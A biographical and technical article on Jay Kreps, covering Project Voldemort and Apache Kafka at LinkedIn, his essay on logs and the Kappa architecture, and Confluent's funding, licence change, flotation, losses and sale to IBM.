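# Jay Kreps: Apache Kafka, Confluent and the Anthropic board

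## Education, first jobs and data systems at LinkedIn

Jay Kreps is an American software engineer. At LinkedIn, the professional social network, he created Apache Kafka with Jun Rao and Neha Narkhede. Kafka is open-source software that stores continuous streams of events and lets many programs read them. In 2014 he co-founded Confluent, a company built on Kafka. He took it public in 2021 and led it until its sale to IBM in March 2026. He joined the board of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, in May 2024 and resigned in May 2026. Some profiles, such as Stackforce's *Jay Kreps*, still list the board seat as current.

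According to Sequoia Capital's 2019 interview *Meet Jay*, Kreps spent one year in high school, then decided to teach himself and persuaded a dozen friends to do the same, but eventually chose to go to college. He earned a bachelor's and a master's degree in computer science at the University of California, Santa Cruz. He studied statistical machine learning there, according to QCon's 2009 conference biography, *Jay Kreps, Principal Engineer, LinkedIn*.

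Kreps started work in April 2005 as a software engineer at Movaris. A year later he moved to NexTag, a comparison-shopping site, as the first employee on its new data mining team. According to The Org's *Jay Kreps*, he designed the team's system for collecting and analysing data on merchant profitability from scratch.

Kreps joined LinkedIn in June 2007 as a senior software engineer and became the founding member of its data platform team, which built algorithms and the infrastructure they ran on. He became a principal engineer and engineering manager in April 2010. From October 2011 until he left in September 2014, he was a principal staff engineer with technical responsibility for storage, search, recommendations and the social graph. The features he worked on included People You May Know, which suggests new contacts, and Who's Viewed My Profile.

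### Four ways of handling data

A database is a program that stores data and handles requests to read or change it. Traditional databases, which LinkedIn bought from Oracle, arrange data in tables and can run complex queries that combine several tables, such as finding which members in one city used to work for the same employer. These queries need a lot of computing resources once the data no longer fits on one machine, because the answer may depend on rows spread across all the machines. *Data Infrastructure at LinkedIn* (Auradkar, Botev and colleagues, 2012) explains that LinkedIn's newer live storage systems ruled out the more complex queries so that the company could add machines freely.

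A key-value store is the most extreme form of that trade-off. It saves each item under a key, retrieves it by that key, and does little else. This is enough for People You May Know, where the key is a member's number and the value is a list of other members' numbers, each with a score for how likely the two people are to know each other.

A message queue connects programs that work at different speeds. One program adds a message and carries on, and another collects the message when that program is ready. For example, when a recruiter opens a member's profile, the web page could put a record of the visit in a queue, and a second program could add the visit to the member's Who's Viewed My Profile list a few seconds later. The recruiter does not have to wait for the list to update. If the second program crashes, the records accumulate in the queue until it restarts.

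Batch processing means working through a large body of stored data at intervals, such as every hour or every night. LinkedIn did this on Hadoop, open-source software that splits a big job across many machines and reruns the pieces that fail. People You May Know processed hundreds of terabytes of data daily, according to Sumbaly, Kreps and colleagues (2012), in *Serving Large-scale Batch Computed Data with Project Voldemort*. Batch results go out of date between runs. A suggestion that a member had dismissed would stay in the list until the next run, so LinkedIn saved dismissals in a separate store and filtered out those suggestions whenever the page loaded.

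### Project Voldemort

LinkedIn's membership grew from 17 million in 2007 to 32 million in 2008 and 55 million in 2009, according to conference slides by Sumbaly and colleagues. In 2008 Kreps and others at the company began Project Voldemort, a key-value store spread over many machines, as an alternative to Oracle for features such as Who's Viewed My Profile. LinkedIn released the code as open source in January 2009.

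The design draws most on Dynamo, the key-value store behind Amazon's shopping cart, which Amazon's engineers described in a 2007 paper. Kreps explained why in a 2009 LinkedIn post, excerpted in dirtysalt's *Project Voldemort*. The team admired Google's Bigtable but saw little point in building something like it without a fast equivalent of the Google file system underneath. Dynamo met the team's needs and looked feasible to build.

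The first problem in such a store is deciding which machine holds which key. Voldemort runs each key through a hash function, which turns it into a number that looks random but is always the same for that key. The possible numbers form a ring, which Voldemort cuts into equal slices, and each slice belongs to one machine. Sumbaly and colleagues give an example with twelve slices, numbered 0 to 11, assigned in turn to machines 0, 1 and 2, so machine 2 holds slice 11 and every key whose hash falls in it.

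Voldemort places further copies by moving clockwise round the ring until it has found enough slices on different machines. With three copies, a key in slice 11 also goes to slice 0 on machine 0 and slice 1 on machine 1. Having more slices than machines makes growth easier, because engineers can move a few slices at a time to a new machine while the site keeps running. Every machine also holds the complete map of the ring, so a client program can fetch the map once and then go straight to the right machine. In Chord, an earlier academic design, each machine held only part of the map, and a request might need several hops. Keeping full maps is practical at LinkedIn because machines there often fail briefly but seldom join or leave for good.

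Copies of the same data can also disagree. Voldemort lets any machine with a copy accept a change, whereas many databases send all changes through one machine that holds the master copy. A broken network link can therefore leave two Voldemort machines with different values for the same key. Voldemort labels each version with a vector clock, which is a set of counters, one for each machine that has handled a change. If machines A and B both start from a version labelled A1 and A makes a change, its version becomes A2. If B makes a change without having seen A's, its version becomes A1, B1. Neither label includes the other, so the changes happened independently, and Voldemort passes both versions to the application to reconcile. If B had received A's change first, its label would be A2, B1, which marks it as the later version.

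The two repair methods also come from Dynamo. In read repair, the system corrects an outdated copy when a read finds one. In hinted handoff, another machine keeps a write meant for an unreachable machine and delivers it once that machine is reachable again.

How often readers get an outdated copy depends on three settings, which engineers choose for each store. *N* is the number of copies, *R* the number of machines that must answer before a read succeeds, and *W* the number that must confirm before a write succeeds. For example, a store might keep three copies, on machines A, B and C, with *R* and *W* both set to 2. If a member changes her job title while C is unreachable, A and B confirm and the write succeeds, but C still has the old title when it comes back. The next read needs answers from two machines, so at least one answer comes from A or B and has the new title, and its vector clock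 marks it as the newer.

In general, a read can miss a completed write only if none of the *R* machines that answer the read are among the *W* machines that confirmed the write. That takes at least *R* + *W* machines, so it can't happen if *R* + *W* is greater than *N*. The other settings for three copies work out as follows.

| *R* | *W* | Does every read meet the latest completed write? | Machines that can fail before reads stop | Machines that can fail before writes stop |
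|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | Yes | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | Yes | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | No | 2 | 2 |

The last row gives the most availability, meaning that requests keep succeeding during failures, but it weakens consistency, so readers may not see the latest data. When *W* is 1, as in the last two rows, two people on either side of a broken network link can both change the same job title and receive confirmations. The guarantee in the first three rows depends on the confirmations coming from the key's own three machines, not from a stand-in.

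Much of LinkedIn's data could tolerate temporary inconsistencies that would be unacceptable in a bank balance. Company Follow, which gives members a feed of news from companies they choose, used two Voldemort stores, one listing the companies each member followed and the other listing each company's followers. Auradkar and colleagues point out that the two could disagree for a while without harm because an Oracle database still held the primary record.

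Kreps reported in the 2009 post that response times for applications handling hundreds of millions of reads and writes a day had fallen from over 400 milliseconds to under 10 after the move to Voldemort, even though the applications stored more data. The gain was large, but the comparison does not show how much of it came from Voldemort's design and how much from simpler queries. By 2012 LinkedIn ran about ten Voldemort clusters with more than a hundred machines in total. The busiest read-write cluster answered around 10,000 requests a second at peak, in 3 milliseconds on average.

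### Loading the results of overnight jobs

People You May Know strained the store in a different way. Most scores changed with each Hadoop run, so LinkedIn had to replace nearly the whole data set while members were using it. Writing the new values one at a time was impractical because each write also changed the index, which the database uses to find a key on disk. The team tried MySQL's bulk-loading command, but it either locked the table or used too much disk space, depending on the version of the storage format. Loading into a second table on the same machines slowed live requests. Loading on a separate set of MySQL machines avoided that, but doubled the number of servers and required copying the data several times.

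The solution that Sumbaly and colleagues describe moves all the heavy work to Hadoop and has three stages:

1. **Build.** A Hadoop job divides the results by destination machine and writes data files, each with a sorted index. Hadoop sorts its output anyway, so the index costs little extra.
2. **Fetch.** Each Voldemort machine copies its own files into a new folder, next to the version in use. The machines pull the files at their own pace and can slow down if live requests begin to suffer.
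3. **Swap.** Once every machine has its files, a controlling program tells them all to switch to the new folder. If one machine fails to switch, the program returns the others to the old version.

A swap moved no data and took about 0.012 milliseconds on average on one of LinkedIn's largest clusters. The old folders stayed on disk, so engineers could undo a faulty batch of recommendations just as quickly.

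The team designed the file format around the difference in speed between memory and disk. Reading data from memory took under 250 nanoseconds and fetching it from disk about 5 milliseconds, some twenty thousand times longer, according to a June 2009 LinkedIn post excerpted in dirtysalt's *Building a terabyte-scale data cycle at LinkedIn with Hadoop and Project Voldemort*. The team therefore wanted indexes small enough to stay in memory. It cut the hash stored for each key from 16 bytes to 8, which shrank the index by 40%. Shorter hashes raise the risk that two keys share one. For *n* keys and *x* possible hashes, the probability of at least one clash is roughly 1 − e^(−*n*²/2*x*). With LinkedIn's 135 million members and 2⁶⁴ possible hashes, this is about 0.0005 (the paper's figure, "less than 0.0004", is slightly too low). With 4 bytes, a clash would have been almost certain. Voldemort keeps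 the full key in the data file to resolve the rare clashes.

In a test on a single machine with 100 gigabytes of data, the new format handled roughly twice as many requests per second as MySQL at the same median response time. Sumbaly and colleagues were testing their own system, with artificial data and evenly spread requests, so the production figures are more informative. One cluster of 25 machines held 123 stores, the largest of them 4.15 terabytes, and performed up to 76 swaps a day. Median response times for People You May Know stayed under 12 milliseconds immediately after a swap and soon fell below 5. These stores kept two copies of the data and read only one, which was safe because a swap replaced both copies together and neither changed between swaps.

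Voldemort was a team effort, and the 2012 paper has six authors. A later O'Reilly conference biography, *Jay Kreps*, also lists him as an original author of Azkaban and Samza. Azkaban is a scheduler that LinkedIn used to run its Hadoop jobs, and Samza processes streams of events as they arrive.

### The problem of moving data

By this point LinkedIn had good systems for computing recommendations and serving them, but moving data between them was harder. Kreps took on the Hadoop project around 2008, after the key-value store had shipped, and later described it in an essay reposted as Jdon's *The Log*. The team set aside a few weeks for getting data in and out and planned to spend the rest of its time on prediction algorithms, but copying the data turned out to be one of the largest parts of the work.

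The Oracle data warehouse was the company's central database for reporting. Extracting data from it quickly was "something of a dark art", and it had already irreversibly reshaped much of the data for reports. The team went back to the original databases and log files, and built another pipeline to carry the results to Voldemort. Each new source needed its own configuration, and the pipelines produced a huge number of errors. When one broke, Hadoop was largely useless, because running good algorithms on bad data only produced more bad data.

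This problem got worse as the features built on Hadoop became popular and other engineers brought lists of data they wanted and systems they wanted to connect. Many of these systems both supplied and received data. If each of *N* systems sends data to all the others, the company needs *N*(*N* − 1) one-way pipelines, which is 20 for five systems and 380 for twenty. LinkedIn had dozens of systems, and most of its data had still not reached Hadoop. Kreps concluded that connecting the systems pair by pair would take a huge number of people, and that nobody would be able to operate the result.

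## The log as an idea, and Kafka as its implementation

Kreps's answer was to connect every system to one central store rather than to every other system. That store was a log, a record in which new entries go only at the end and old ones never change. Each entry has a number that fixes its place in the order. Entry 7 comes after entry 6 whatever the machines' clocks showed, so the numbers can stand in for time when those clocks disagree.

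Programmers also use "log" for the text file in which a program records its requests and errors. People read those files to find out what went wrong, whereas the logs Kreps had in mind contain structured entries for other programs to read. This kind of log keeps its entries after they have been read, unlike a typical message queue, which deletes a message once a program has handled it. Each reader only has to keep track of the number of the entry it has reached, so several programs can read the same entries independently, and any of them can go back to earlier ones.

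These ideas predate Kafka. Databases have used logs since at least IBM's System R in the 1970s. A database writes each change to a log before updating its tables so it can recover after a crash, and many databases also send the log to other machines to keep copies current. LinkedIn already had Databus, which passed changes in its Oracle databases to the search index and the social graph. Kleppmann (2015), in *Using logs to build a solid data infrastructure*, credits Kreps, Neha Narkhede and Chris Riccomini with working out a style of building applications around logs, but adds that some people had known the underlying ideas for a long time.

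### The argument of "The Log"

Kreps made the general case in December 2013 in "The Log", the essay that Jdon reposted. It starts from the principle that two identical, deterministic programs that begin in the same state and process the same inputs in the same order will finish in the same state. Deterministic means that the result depends only on the inputs, and not on other things such as the time of day.

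For example, suppose two machines each store a number, starting at zero, and receive the commands "add 1" and "double". A machine that adds first ends with 2, and one that doubles first ends with 1. If the commands arrive over a network in different orders, the machines' numbers differ from then on. If both machines read the commands from one log, they reach the same number, and an engineer can describe the state of each by the number of the last entry it processed. Kreps conceded that the principle amounts to saying "deterministic processing is deterministic". The principle is still useful because it reduces the problem of keeping many machines in the same state to giving them all the same log.

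The essay then connects logs to tables. A bank's list of credits and debits is a log, and its list of current balances is a table. Suppose the log is "Ana +100, Ben +50, Ana −30". Applying the entries in order gives a table with 70 for Ana and 50 for Ben. Stopping after the second entry gives the earlier table, in which Ana had 100. Nobody could recover that table from the final balances alone. A database can also do the reverse and publish every change to a table as a log, which another system can use to build its own copy.

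A complete log would eventually fill any disk. Kafka therefore offers log compaction, which removes an entry once a newer one exists for the same key. This keeps the latest state but loses the history. Compaction suits entries that give a whole new value, such as "Ana's balance is 70". If entries record changes instead, such as "Ana −30", deleting the older ones would make the balance wrong.

Kreps's third use for the log was to simplify LinkedIn's data pipelines. If 10 sources supply 8 destinations directly, the company needs up to 80 pipelines. With a shared log, it needs 18 connections, one for each system. Each destination reads at its own pace, so Hadoop can load data every hour while a search index stays within seconds of the latest entry.

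The essay's example is a page that shows a job posting. Besides showing the job, LinkedIn had to send each view to Hadoop, check whether the viewer was copying the site's content in bulk, update the statistics for whoever posted the job, and avoid recommending the same job too often. Without a log, the page's code has to deal with the systems that handle all these tasks, whereas with a log it records that a member saw the job and the other systems read that entry. Engineers can add another reader without changing the page.

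The fall from 80 to 18 overstates the saving in work, because each destination still has to interpret data from ten sources. Kreps acknowledged that the log was only infrastructure and that data formats remained a problem. He wanted the team that produced the data to clean it before publishing, because they knew it best. He also answered the complaint that keeping a separate copy of everything is wasteful by pointing out that LinkedIn's log, which held over 75 terabytes per data centre, used large, cheap disks and that many systems shared the cost. But a shared log concentrates risk, because its failure affects every system connected to it.

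### Who built Kafka

Kreps wrote early Kafka code over a Christmas holiday while at LinkedIn, according to Confluent. He named it after the novelist Franz Kafka because he liked Kafka's work and thought a writer's name suited a system optimised for writing. LinkedIn released the code in January 2011. In October 2012 Kafka became a full project of the Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit that looks after open-source software.

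Narkhede and Jun Rao designed the system with Kreps and wrote its first research paper with him. Rao had done research on scalable databases and query processing, according to SE Radio's *Apache Kafka*, and had co-written a paper on building a data store from a log. Kreps's essay calls him one of Kafka's earliest engineers. An Apache Kafka conference abstract from 2011 credits LinkedIn's search, network and analytics (SNA) team as a whole.

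*Kafka*, a paper Kreps, Narkhede and Rao wrote for the NetDB workshop in June 2011, explained why LinkedIn did not use an existing product. Business messaging systems tracked every message individually, which was unnecessary for page views, and slowed down when unread messages piled up. Newer systems such as Facebook's Scribe handled large volumes, but mostly to load them into Hadoop for later analysis. LinkedIn wanted the same data to reach Hadoop and, within a few seconds, its live features.

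### The path of one event

Suppose a member opens a job posting. The program that serves the page is a producer. It sends a record of the view to "job views", which is a topic, or named stream of events. Kafka's servers, called brokers, store the topic in partitions, each of which is a separate log. The producer can pick a partition at random or by a key. If the key is the member's ID, all of that member's views go to the same partition and stay in order.

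The broker adds the record to the end of the partition's newest file, and the record's position determines its offset. In the 2011 version, offsets counted bytes. The first message had offset 0, and if it took up 215 bytes, the next had offset 215. By 2014 Kreps was describing the offset as an entry number.

Programs that read the topic are called consumers. A consumer asks the broker for data starting at a given offset, so it never receives more than it can handle. Consumers work in groups. Every group gets all the messages, but only one consumer in the group reads each partition. If the topic has twelve partitions and the statistics team runs a group of three consumers, each takes four. The recommendations team can run a separate group that also reads all twelve.

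The consumers in a group divide the partitions among themselves without a central manager. Each one reads the lists of partitions and consumers from ZooKeeper, a separate program for coordinating machines, then sorts the lists and claims its share. If a consumer fails, the others repeat the calculation and continue from its last saved offset. Because each partition has only one reader in the group, consumers don't have to coordinate over each message, but a thirteenth consumer in the statistics group would receive no messages.

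Brokers keep messages for a set period, typically seven days in 2011, and then delete them, whether or not anyone has read them. This makes replay possible. If the statistics team finds on Thursday that its program has been miscounting since Monday, it can fix the program, go back to Monday's offset and process the views again without affecting the recommendations group.

### Why Kafka is fast

Mechanical disks are slow mainly when they have to jump between locations. Kafka avoids most of these jumps by writing at the end of a file and reading forwards. Because an offset gives a message's location, the broker does not need a large index of message numbers, which would require more jumps. It keeps only a short list of each file's starting offset in memory.

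Kafka also handles messages in batches. A producer can send many in one request, and a consumer typically fetches hundreds of kilobytes per request. This spreads the fixed overhead of each network request and disk operation over many messages.

Kafka leaves caching to the operating system, which already keeps recently used file data in spare memory. Consumers are usually only slightly behind producers, so the data they need is often still there. Kafka therefore doesn't need a second copy in its own memory, and the cache survives if the Kafka program restarts. A Linux function called sendfile then passes data from the file to the network directly, which avoids two of the usual four copies.

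### The 2011 tests

Kreps and his co-authors compared Kafka with ActiveMQ and RabbitMQ, two popular open-source messaging systems. They used two Linux machines joined by a one-gigabit network link, with one machine as the broker and the other as the producer or consumer.

In the first test, a single producer sent 10 million messages of 200 bytes each. Kafka handled 50,000 messages a second when the producer sent them one at a time and 400,000 when it sent them in batches of 50. According to the paper, these rates were orders of magnitude higher than ActiveMQ's and at least twice RabbitMQ's. The authors found no easy way to batch messages in ActiveMQ or RabbitMQ and assumed a batch size of one for both. Storage overhead explains part of the gap with ActiveMQ, which added 144 bytes to each message, compared with Kafka's 9.

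In the second test, a single consumer read 10 million messages. Kafka managed 22,000 a second, more than four times the rate of either rival. One Kafka producer could send single messages more than twice as fast as that, so a busy topic would need several consumers. All the messages fitted in memory, so the test did not measure how quickly Kafka could read old data from disk.

The biggest omission was reliability. Kafka's producer did not wait for the broker to confirm that a message had arrived, which made it faster but meant that messages could disappear unnoticed. Kafka also had no replication. It kept only one copy of each message, so if a broker's disks failed permanently, any messages that consumers had not yet read were lost. The tests are therefore little guide to how fast Kafka would be with data that a company could not risk losing. Kreps and colleagues pointed out that both rivals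 had more features, and presented the results as an illustration of what a specialised system could gain.

LinkedIn was already using Kafka for close to a billion messages a day, with an average delay of about 10 seconds from the website to the analysis systems. By December 2013 the figure was over 60 billion a day. Kafka had also gained replication by then, so if the leading copy of a partition fails, another takes over. Apache Kafka's *Getting Started*, the documentation for version 0.8, calls Kafka a "replicated commit log service".

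### Processing streams: Samza and the Lambda article

Kreps wanted to use the log for processing data as well as moving it. LinkedIn built Samza, which runs programs that read from logs, compute results, and write them to other logs. Samza lets a program that counts job views, for example, keep its running count in a local table and record every change to that table in a log. If the machine fails, a replacement rebuilds the table from the log, as in the essay's example of a bank's balances.

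In 2014 O'Reilly published Kreps's *I Heart Logs*, a short book based on his blog posts. Its first chapter, online as O'Reilly's *Chapter 1. Introduction*, extends the arithmetic example to compare two ways of using a log. Every machine can run the logged commands itself, or one leader can run them and log the results for the others to copy.

In July that year, Kreps responded to a popular design by the engineer Nathan Marz in an O'Reilly article, *Questioning the Lambda Architecture*. The Lambda architecture runs a batch system and a streaming system in parallel on the same data. The streaming system gives quick results, the batch system gives slower ones from the full history, and the application combines them. Kreps liked that the design kept the original data and addressed the need to reprocess it, since every change to a program's code means computing its results again. But he objected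 that engineers had to write the same logic for two complicated systems and keep both versions in agreement.

LinkedIn had tried this several times. It even built a programming interface that let the same code run on either system, but engineers fixing a problem then had to understand Hadoop, the streaming system and the interface. Twitter had similar trouble, according to muratbuffalo's *The Lambda and the Kappa Architectures* (2018). Kreps proposed using a single streaming system and replaying the log whenever the code changed:

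1. Keep as much history in Kafka as the company might need to reprocess, such as 30 days.
2. Start a second copy of the program, with the new code, at the beginning of that history, and send its results to a new table.
3. When the second copy has caught up, switch the application to the new table.
4. Stop the old program and delete the old table.

He suggested calling this the Kappa architecture, though he thought the idea might be too simple to deserve a Greek letter. Kappa temporarily needs twice the storage for results, while Lambda runs two systems all the time, and Kreps considered their overall resource use roughly equal. He claimed Kappa's advantage was simplicity, based on LinkedIn's experience with Samza, but gave no measurements comparing the two designs. Replay can go back only as far as the stored history, although LinkedIn was by then keeping more than a petabyte in Kafka. He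 still recommended batch processing on its own for work that could wait.

### Order across partitions

Splitting a stream into partitions weakens the ordering that made the log attractive, because Kafka keeps messages in order within each partition but not between partitions. If a bank uses account numbers as keys, the withdrawal and deposit for a transfer between two accounts may go to different partitions, and a consumer could see the deposit first. The principle about identical programs can also fail, because two copies of a program that each read the same two partitions may receive the messages in different combined orders and end in different states.

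Kreps replied in the 2013 essay that LinkedIn had not found this a major limitation. Hundreds or thousands of separate programs write to the log, so their events often have no meaningful overall order to preserve, and a well-chosen key keeps related events together. This argument is convincing for page views, where one member's activity rarely depends on another's, but weaker for the bank transfer, which involves two keys. The bank could put everything in one partition, but it could not then share the work between machines.

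### The dispute over "exactly-once"

The 2011 version of Kafka guaranteed that each message would be delivered at least once. If a consumer crashed after processing a message but before saving its offset, its replacement would process that message again. Its developers thought that preventing this was unnecessary for LinkedIn's uses and left applications to remove duplicates.

In 2017 Kafka added a guarantee that its developers called "exactly-once", and some engineers objected that no system could provide such a guarantee. When a sender gets no reply, it can't determine whether the network lost the message or the confirmation. It has to either resend the message and risk a duplicate, or not resend it and risk losing it.

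Kreps and other Kafka developers replied that the guarantee concerned the effect of a message, not how many times it crossed the network. Producers number their messages, so a broker can recognise a repeat and discard it. A program that reads from Kafka and writes back to it can also save its results and its new offset in one transaction, so both take effect or neither does. If the program crashes halfway, its replacement starts from the old offset, and consumers set to read only completed transactions never see the unfinished results.

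Both sides were right about different things. The transaction covers only what happens inside Kafka, so a program that also sends an email can still send it twice if it crashes at the wrong moment. An outside database can avoid duplicates by saving the results and the offset together, which is how LinkedIn was loading Kafka data into Hadoop in 2011. The guarantee also needed further work. Version 4.0 completed a change that made failed producers less likely to leave transactions behind, according to Apache Kafka's release announcement (2025).

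### Kafka in 2026

Version 4.0, released in March 2025, was the first major version to run entirely without ZooKeeper, so companies no longer have to run a second system alongside Kafka. It also introduced an early form of share groups, which let several consumers read from the same partition and confirm messages individually. This lifts the 2011 limit of one consumer per partition within a group and makes Kafka more useful for handing out independent tasks. Share groups became ready for production use in February 2026 with version 4.2, according to Confluent's *Apache Kafka 4.2.0 Release Announcement*. Maison (2026) reports in *Kafka Monthly Digest* that the latest version, 4.4.0, came out on 22 October 2026 with 26 improvement proposals.

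On 2 March 2026 Kafka's developers voted to accept a larger change, called diskless topics (Prat 2026, *KIP-1150 Accepted, and the Road Ahead*). These would keep messages in a cloud provider's storage service instead of on the brokers' disks, so a company could add or remove brokers without moving the stored data. Kafka would still have to assign offsets and preserve the order of messages within each partition. Diskless topics were not yet generally available in late August, according to SoftwareMill's *Diskless Kafka*.

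## Confluent from its founding to the sale to IBM

Kreps, Narkhede and Rao founded Confluent on 23 September 2014 to build a business on Kafka. LinkedIn had given the project to the Apache Software Foundation, whose licence lets anyone use, change and resell the code without paying, so Confluent had to find something else to charge for.

Kreps became Confluent's chief executive. The venture capital firm Benchmark led the company's first funding round, of $6.9 million, and LinkedIn also invested. Index Ventures led a $24 million round in 2015 and Sequoia Capital a $50 million round in 2017. By April 2020 investors valued the company at $4.5 billion.

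### Charging for free software

Support was the simplest thing to sell. A bank can download Kafka for free, but it still needs people who can repair it at any hour if payments stop. Confluent's founders knew the code better than almost anyone, so a bank might reasonably pay them a yearly fee for support. But other firms can learn the code and sell support too, and customers need less help as the software improves and their own engineers gain experience.

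Confluent's next source of income was additional software. In 2015 it released Confluent Platform, a package of Kafka and related tools, and a year later it added features that only paying customers could use in production, such as a control panel for monitoring streams. This approach, often called "open core", gives customers a reason to keep paying. The company has to hold back enough features to attract paying customers, but holding back too many may keep engineers from adopting the free version.

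In 2017 Confluent announced Confluent Cloud, a service that runs Kafka on machines Confluent rents from Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Customers pay for what they use. A retailer that wants to stream its sales data doesn't need to install brokers, replace failed disks or plan upgrades. Even a company that could run Kafka itself may pay to avoid that work. Confluent pays for the machines and the engineers, and hopes to run Kafka for thousands of customers more cheaply than each could alone.

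Most users of Kafka never paid Confluent. More than 150,000 organisations use Kafka, according to *My Confluent Chapter*, a farewell post by Waehner, a manager who joined Confluent in 2017. Confluent had about 6,500 customers when IBM agreed to buy it. The free users still helped the company, because engineers who already knew Kafka were easier to sell to, but they also showed paying customers that they could manage without Confluent.

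### The 2018 licence change

The hosted service brought Confluent into competition with the companies whose machines it rented. In November 2018 Amazon announced a hosted Kafka service. On 14 December Confluent changed the licence on several of its free tools, though not on Kafka. The tools included KSQL, which lets engineers query streams in a language similar to the one they use for databases, and Schema Registry, which tracks the data format in each stream.

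These tools had carried the Apache licence. Under the new Confluent Community License, anyone could still read, modify and redistribute the code, and use it in commercial products. The main restriction was on selling it as a hosted service that competed with Confluent's. For example, a bank could use KSQL to look for fraud, and a software company could build KSQL into a fraud detection product and sell that online, but a cloud provider could not offer KSQL itself as a service. Versions already released stayed under the Apache licence.

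Kreps gave his reasons in a post on Confluent's blog. He argued that as companies moved their systems to the cloud, hosted services would have to fund much of the work on open software. Some cloud providers worked with the companies that wrote the code and shared that income with them. Others took the code, sold it as a service and put their own effort into proprietary products. Kreps did not accuse them of wrongdoing, since the licences allowed it. Confluent could have responded by writing more proprietary software and giving less away, but he preferred to keep the code available to nearly everyone and restrict only the use that threatened the income paying for it.

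Critics objected that such a licence is not open source. The most widely used definition of the term, maintained by the non-profit Open Source Initiative, requires that a licence allow use in any field of activity, including a competing business. Confluent accepted that its new licence did not meet this definition.

If a hosting company raises its prices, a customer using open-source software can move it to another host. A customer that relied on hosted KSQL could not switch hosts, although it could still run KSQL on its own machines. Kreps was probably right that the change made no difference to most users at the time, but the critics were concerned about what those users could do later if they became unhappy with Confluent.

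Kafka kept the Apache licence, which Confluent alone had no power to change, so Amazon could go on selling hosted Kafka. Competitors could also write their own versions of the restricted tools. Aiven, a Finnish hosting company, developed an open-source alternative to Schema Registry, and Amazon introduced its own registry in 2020. Confluent's licence for those tools could make more work for competitors but couldn't keep them out of the market. Confluent Cloud grew quickly in the following years, but it is hard to tell how much the licence contributed, because demand for hosted software in general was also growing quickly.

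### The flotation

Confluent filed its prospectus, the document that describes a company to potential investors, on 1 June 2021. In a letter to those investors, Kreps cited the old saying that a fox knows many things but a hedgehog knows one big thing, and called Confluent "a company that knows a very big thing". He repeated the line in a 2025 email to staff, which Confluent published.

Confluent sold 23 million shares at $36 each, above the $29 to $33 it had first proposed, and raised $828 million. The price valued the company at about $9.1 billion. The shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 24 June and closed that day at $45.02, up 25%, which gave the buyers a gain of about $207 million. The rise was good publicity, but it also suggests that Confluent could have charged more.

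The public bought Class A shares, which had one vote each, while the founders, employees and earlier investors held Class B shares, which had ten. The new shareholders therefore owned about 9% of the company but had only about 1% of the votes. Founders often favour this arrangement because it protects them from outside investors who want quick results. Kreps did not have sole control, since his co-founders and the venture capital firms also held Class B shares.

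### Growth, losses and layoffs

Confluent's revenue quadrupled between 2020 and 2024, and the hosted service's share of it grew from about an eighth to just over half. The company lost money every year. The figures below are in millions of dollars.

| Year | Total revenue | Revenue from Confluent Cloud | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 237 | 31 | 230 |
| 2021 | 388 | 94 | 343 |
| 2022 | 586 | 211 | 453 |
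| 2023 | 777 | 349 | 443 |
| 2024 | 964 | 492 | 345 |

Confluent lost 97 cents for every dollar of revenue in 2020 and 36 cents in 2024. Shares given to employees as pay made up a large part of its costs. Paying in shares uses no cash, so the company was in less danger of running out of money than the losses suggest. But it is a real cost to the other shareholders, because each new share reduces the portion of the company that each existing share represents.

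Confluent's shares rose above $90 in November 2021, when investors were paying very high prices for fast-growing software companies. The price then fell sharply as interest rates rose and investors began to care more about profits. In January 2023 Kreps cut about 8% of the staff, roughly 220 people.

In November 2023 Confluent's shares lost more than 40% in a day, after the company forecast slower growth and said it would change how it sold the cloud service. Its salespeople had focused on getting customers to commit in advance to spending a certain amount, but Kreps wanted them to focus on how much customers used. The change made it easier for a customer to start small, but it also made revenue harder to predict, because a customer could cut its bill by sending less data.

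Confluent also widened its range of products by buying Immerok, a company working on the stream-processing software Apache Flink, in 2023, and WarpStream, whose version of Kafka runs inside a customer's own cloud account, in 2024. Waehner says Confluent repeatedly found the open-source project that was becoming the standard for a task, invested in it and then sold a managed version. He was an employee looking back fondly on his time there, but the products support his description.

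By the time of the sale, according to Waehner, Confluent Cloud was bringing in $624 million a year, and about 1,500 customers were each spending at least $100,000. Subscriptions of all kinds brought in $1.12 billion. The cloud service's growth slowed from 65% in 2023 to 41% in 2024 and about 27% in 2025.

### The sale to IBM

Reuters reported in October 2025 that Confluent was exploring a sale. On 8 December IBM announced that it would buy the company for $31 a share in cash. The offer gave Confluent an enterprise value of $11 billion, which is the price of all its shares plus its debts, minus its cash.

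Confluent's board and a special committee of independent directors approved the deal. According to IBM (2025), shareholders with about 62% of the votes had already agreed to support it and oppose any competing deal. Approval was therefore almost certain before the other shareholders voted. Shareholders voted in February 2026, and IBM completed the purchase on 17 March, earlier than the mid-2026 date it had given.

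In his email to staff on the day of the announcement, Kreps acknowledged that the news might be surprising. He argued mainly that IBM could bring Confluent's software to far more organisations, because IBM already worked with many of the largest companies that run some systems in the cloud and some in their own data centres. He also said that IBM shared his view of how companies would use data, including for AI, and that Confluent would remain a distinct brand and business.

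Kreps pointed to IBM's earlier purchases of Red Hat and HashiCorp as evidence that it supported open source. Red Hat is a good example, because it built a large business on software that others could use freely. HashiCorp is a more complicated example, because in 2023, before IBM bought it, the company moved its main products to a licence that restricts competitors, much as Confluent had done with its tools in 2018.

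The email announcing the sale did not discuss the share price or the slower growth of the cloud service, which is unsurprising because such emails are meant to reassure employees. Waehner agreed that IBM could give Confluent opportunities that a company of its size would struggle to get alone. He also thought that a company with nearly $70 billion in revenue would have a different culture and priorities from one led by its founder, and he chose not to stay.

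### Comparing the sale price with the offer price

IBM paid $31 a share, 14% below the IPO price of $36 in June 2021 and 31% below the close on the first day of trading. Between the IPO and the announcement of the sale, the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, rose by more than half.

Other shareholders did much better. IBM paid $31 a share, 34% more than the closing price of $23.14 on the last trading day before the announcement. The investors who put in $6.9 million in 2014 had paid a tiny fraction of IBM's price for their shares.

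Confluent as a whole also sold for more than its value when it went public. Each share sold for less because the company had issued many more shares in the meantime, largely to employees. The two totals are not exactly comparable, because the $9.1 billion in 2021 was the value of the shares alone and the $11 billion in 2025 was an enterprise value.

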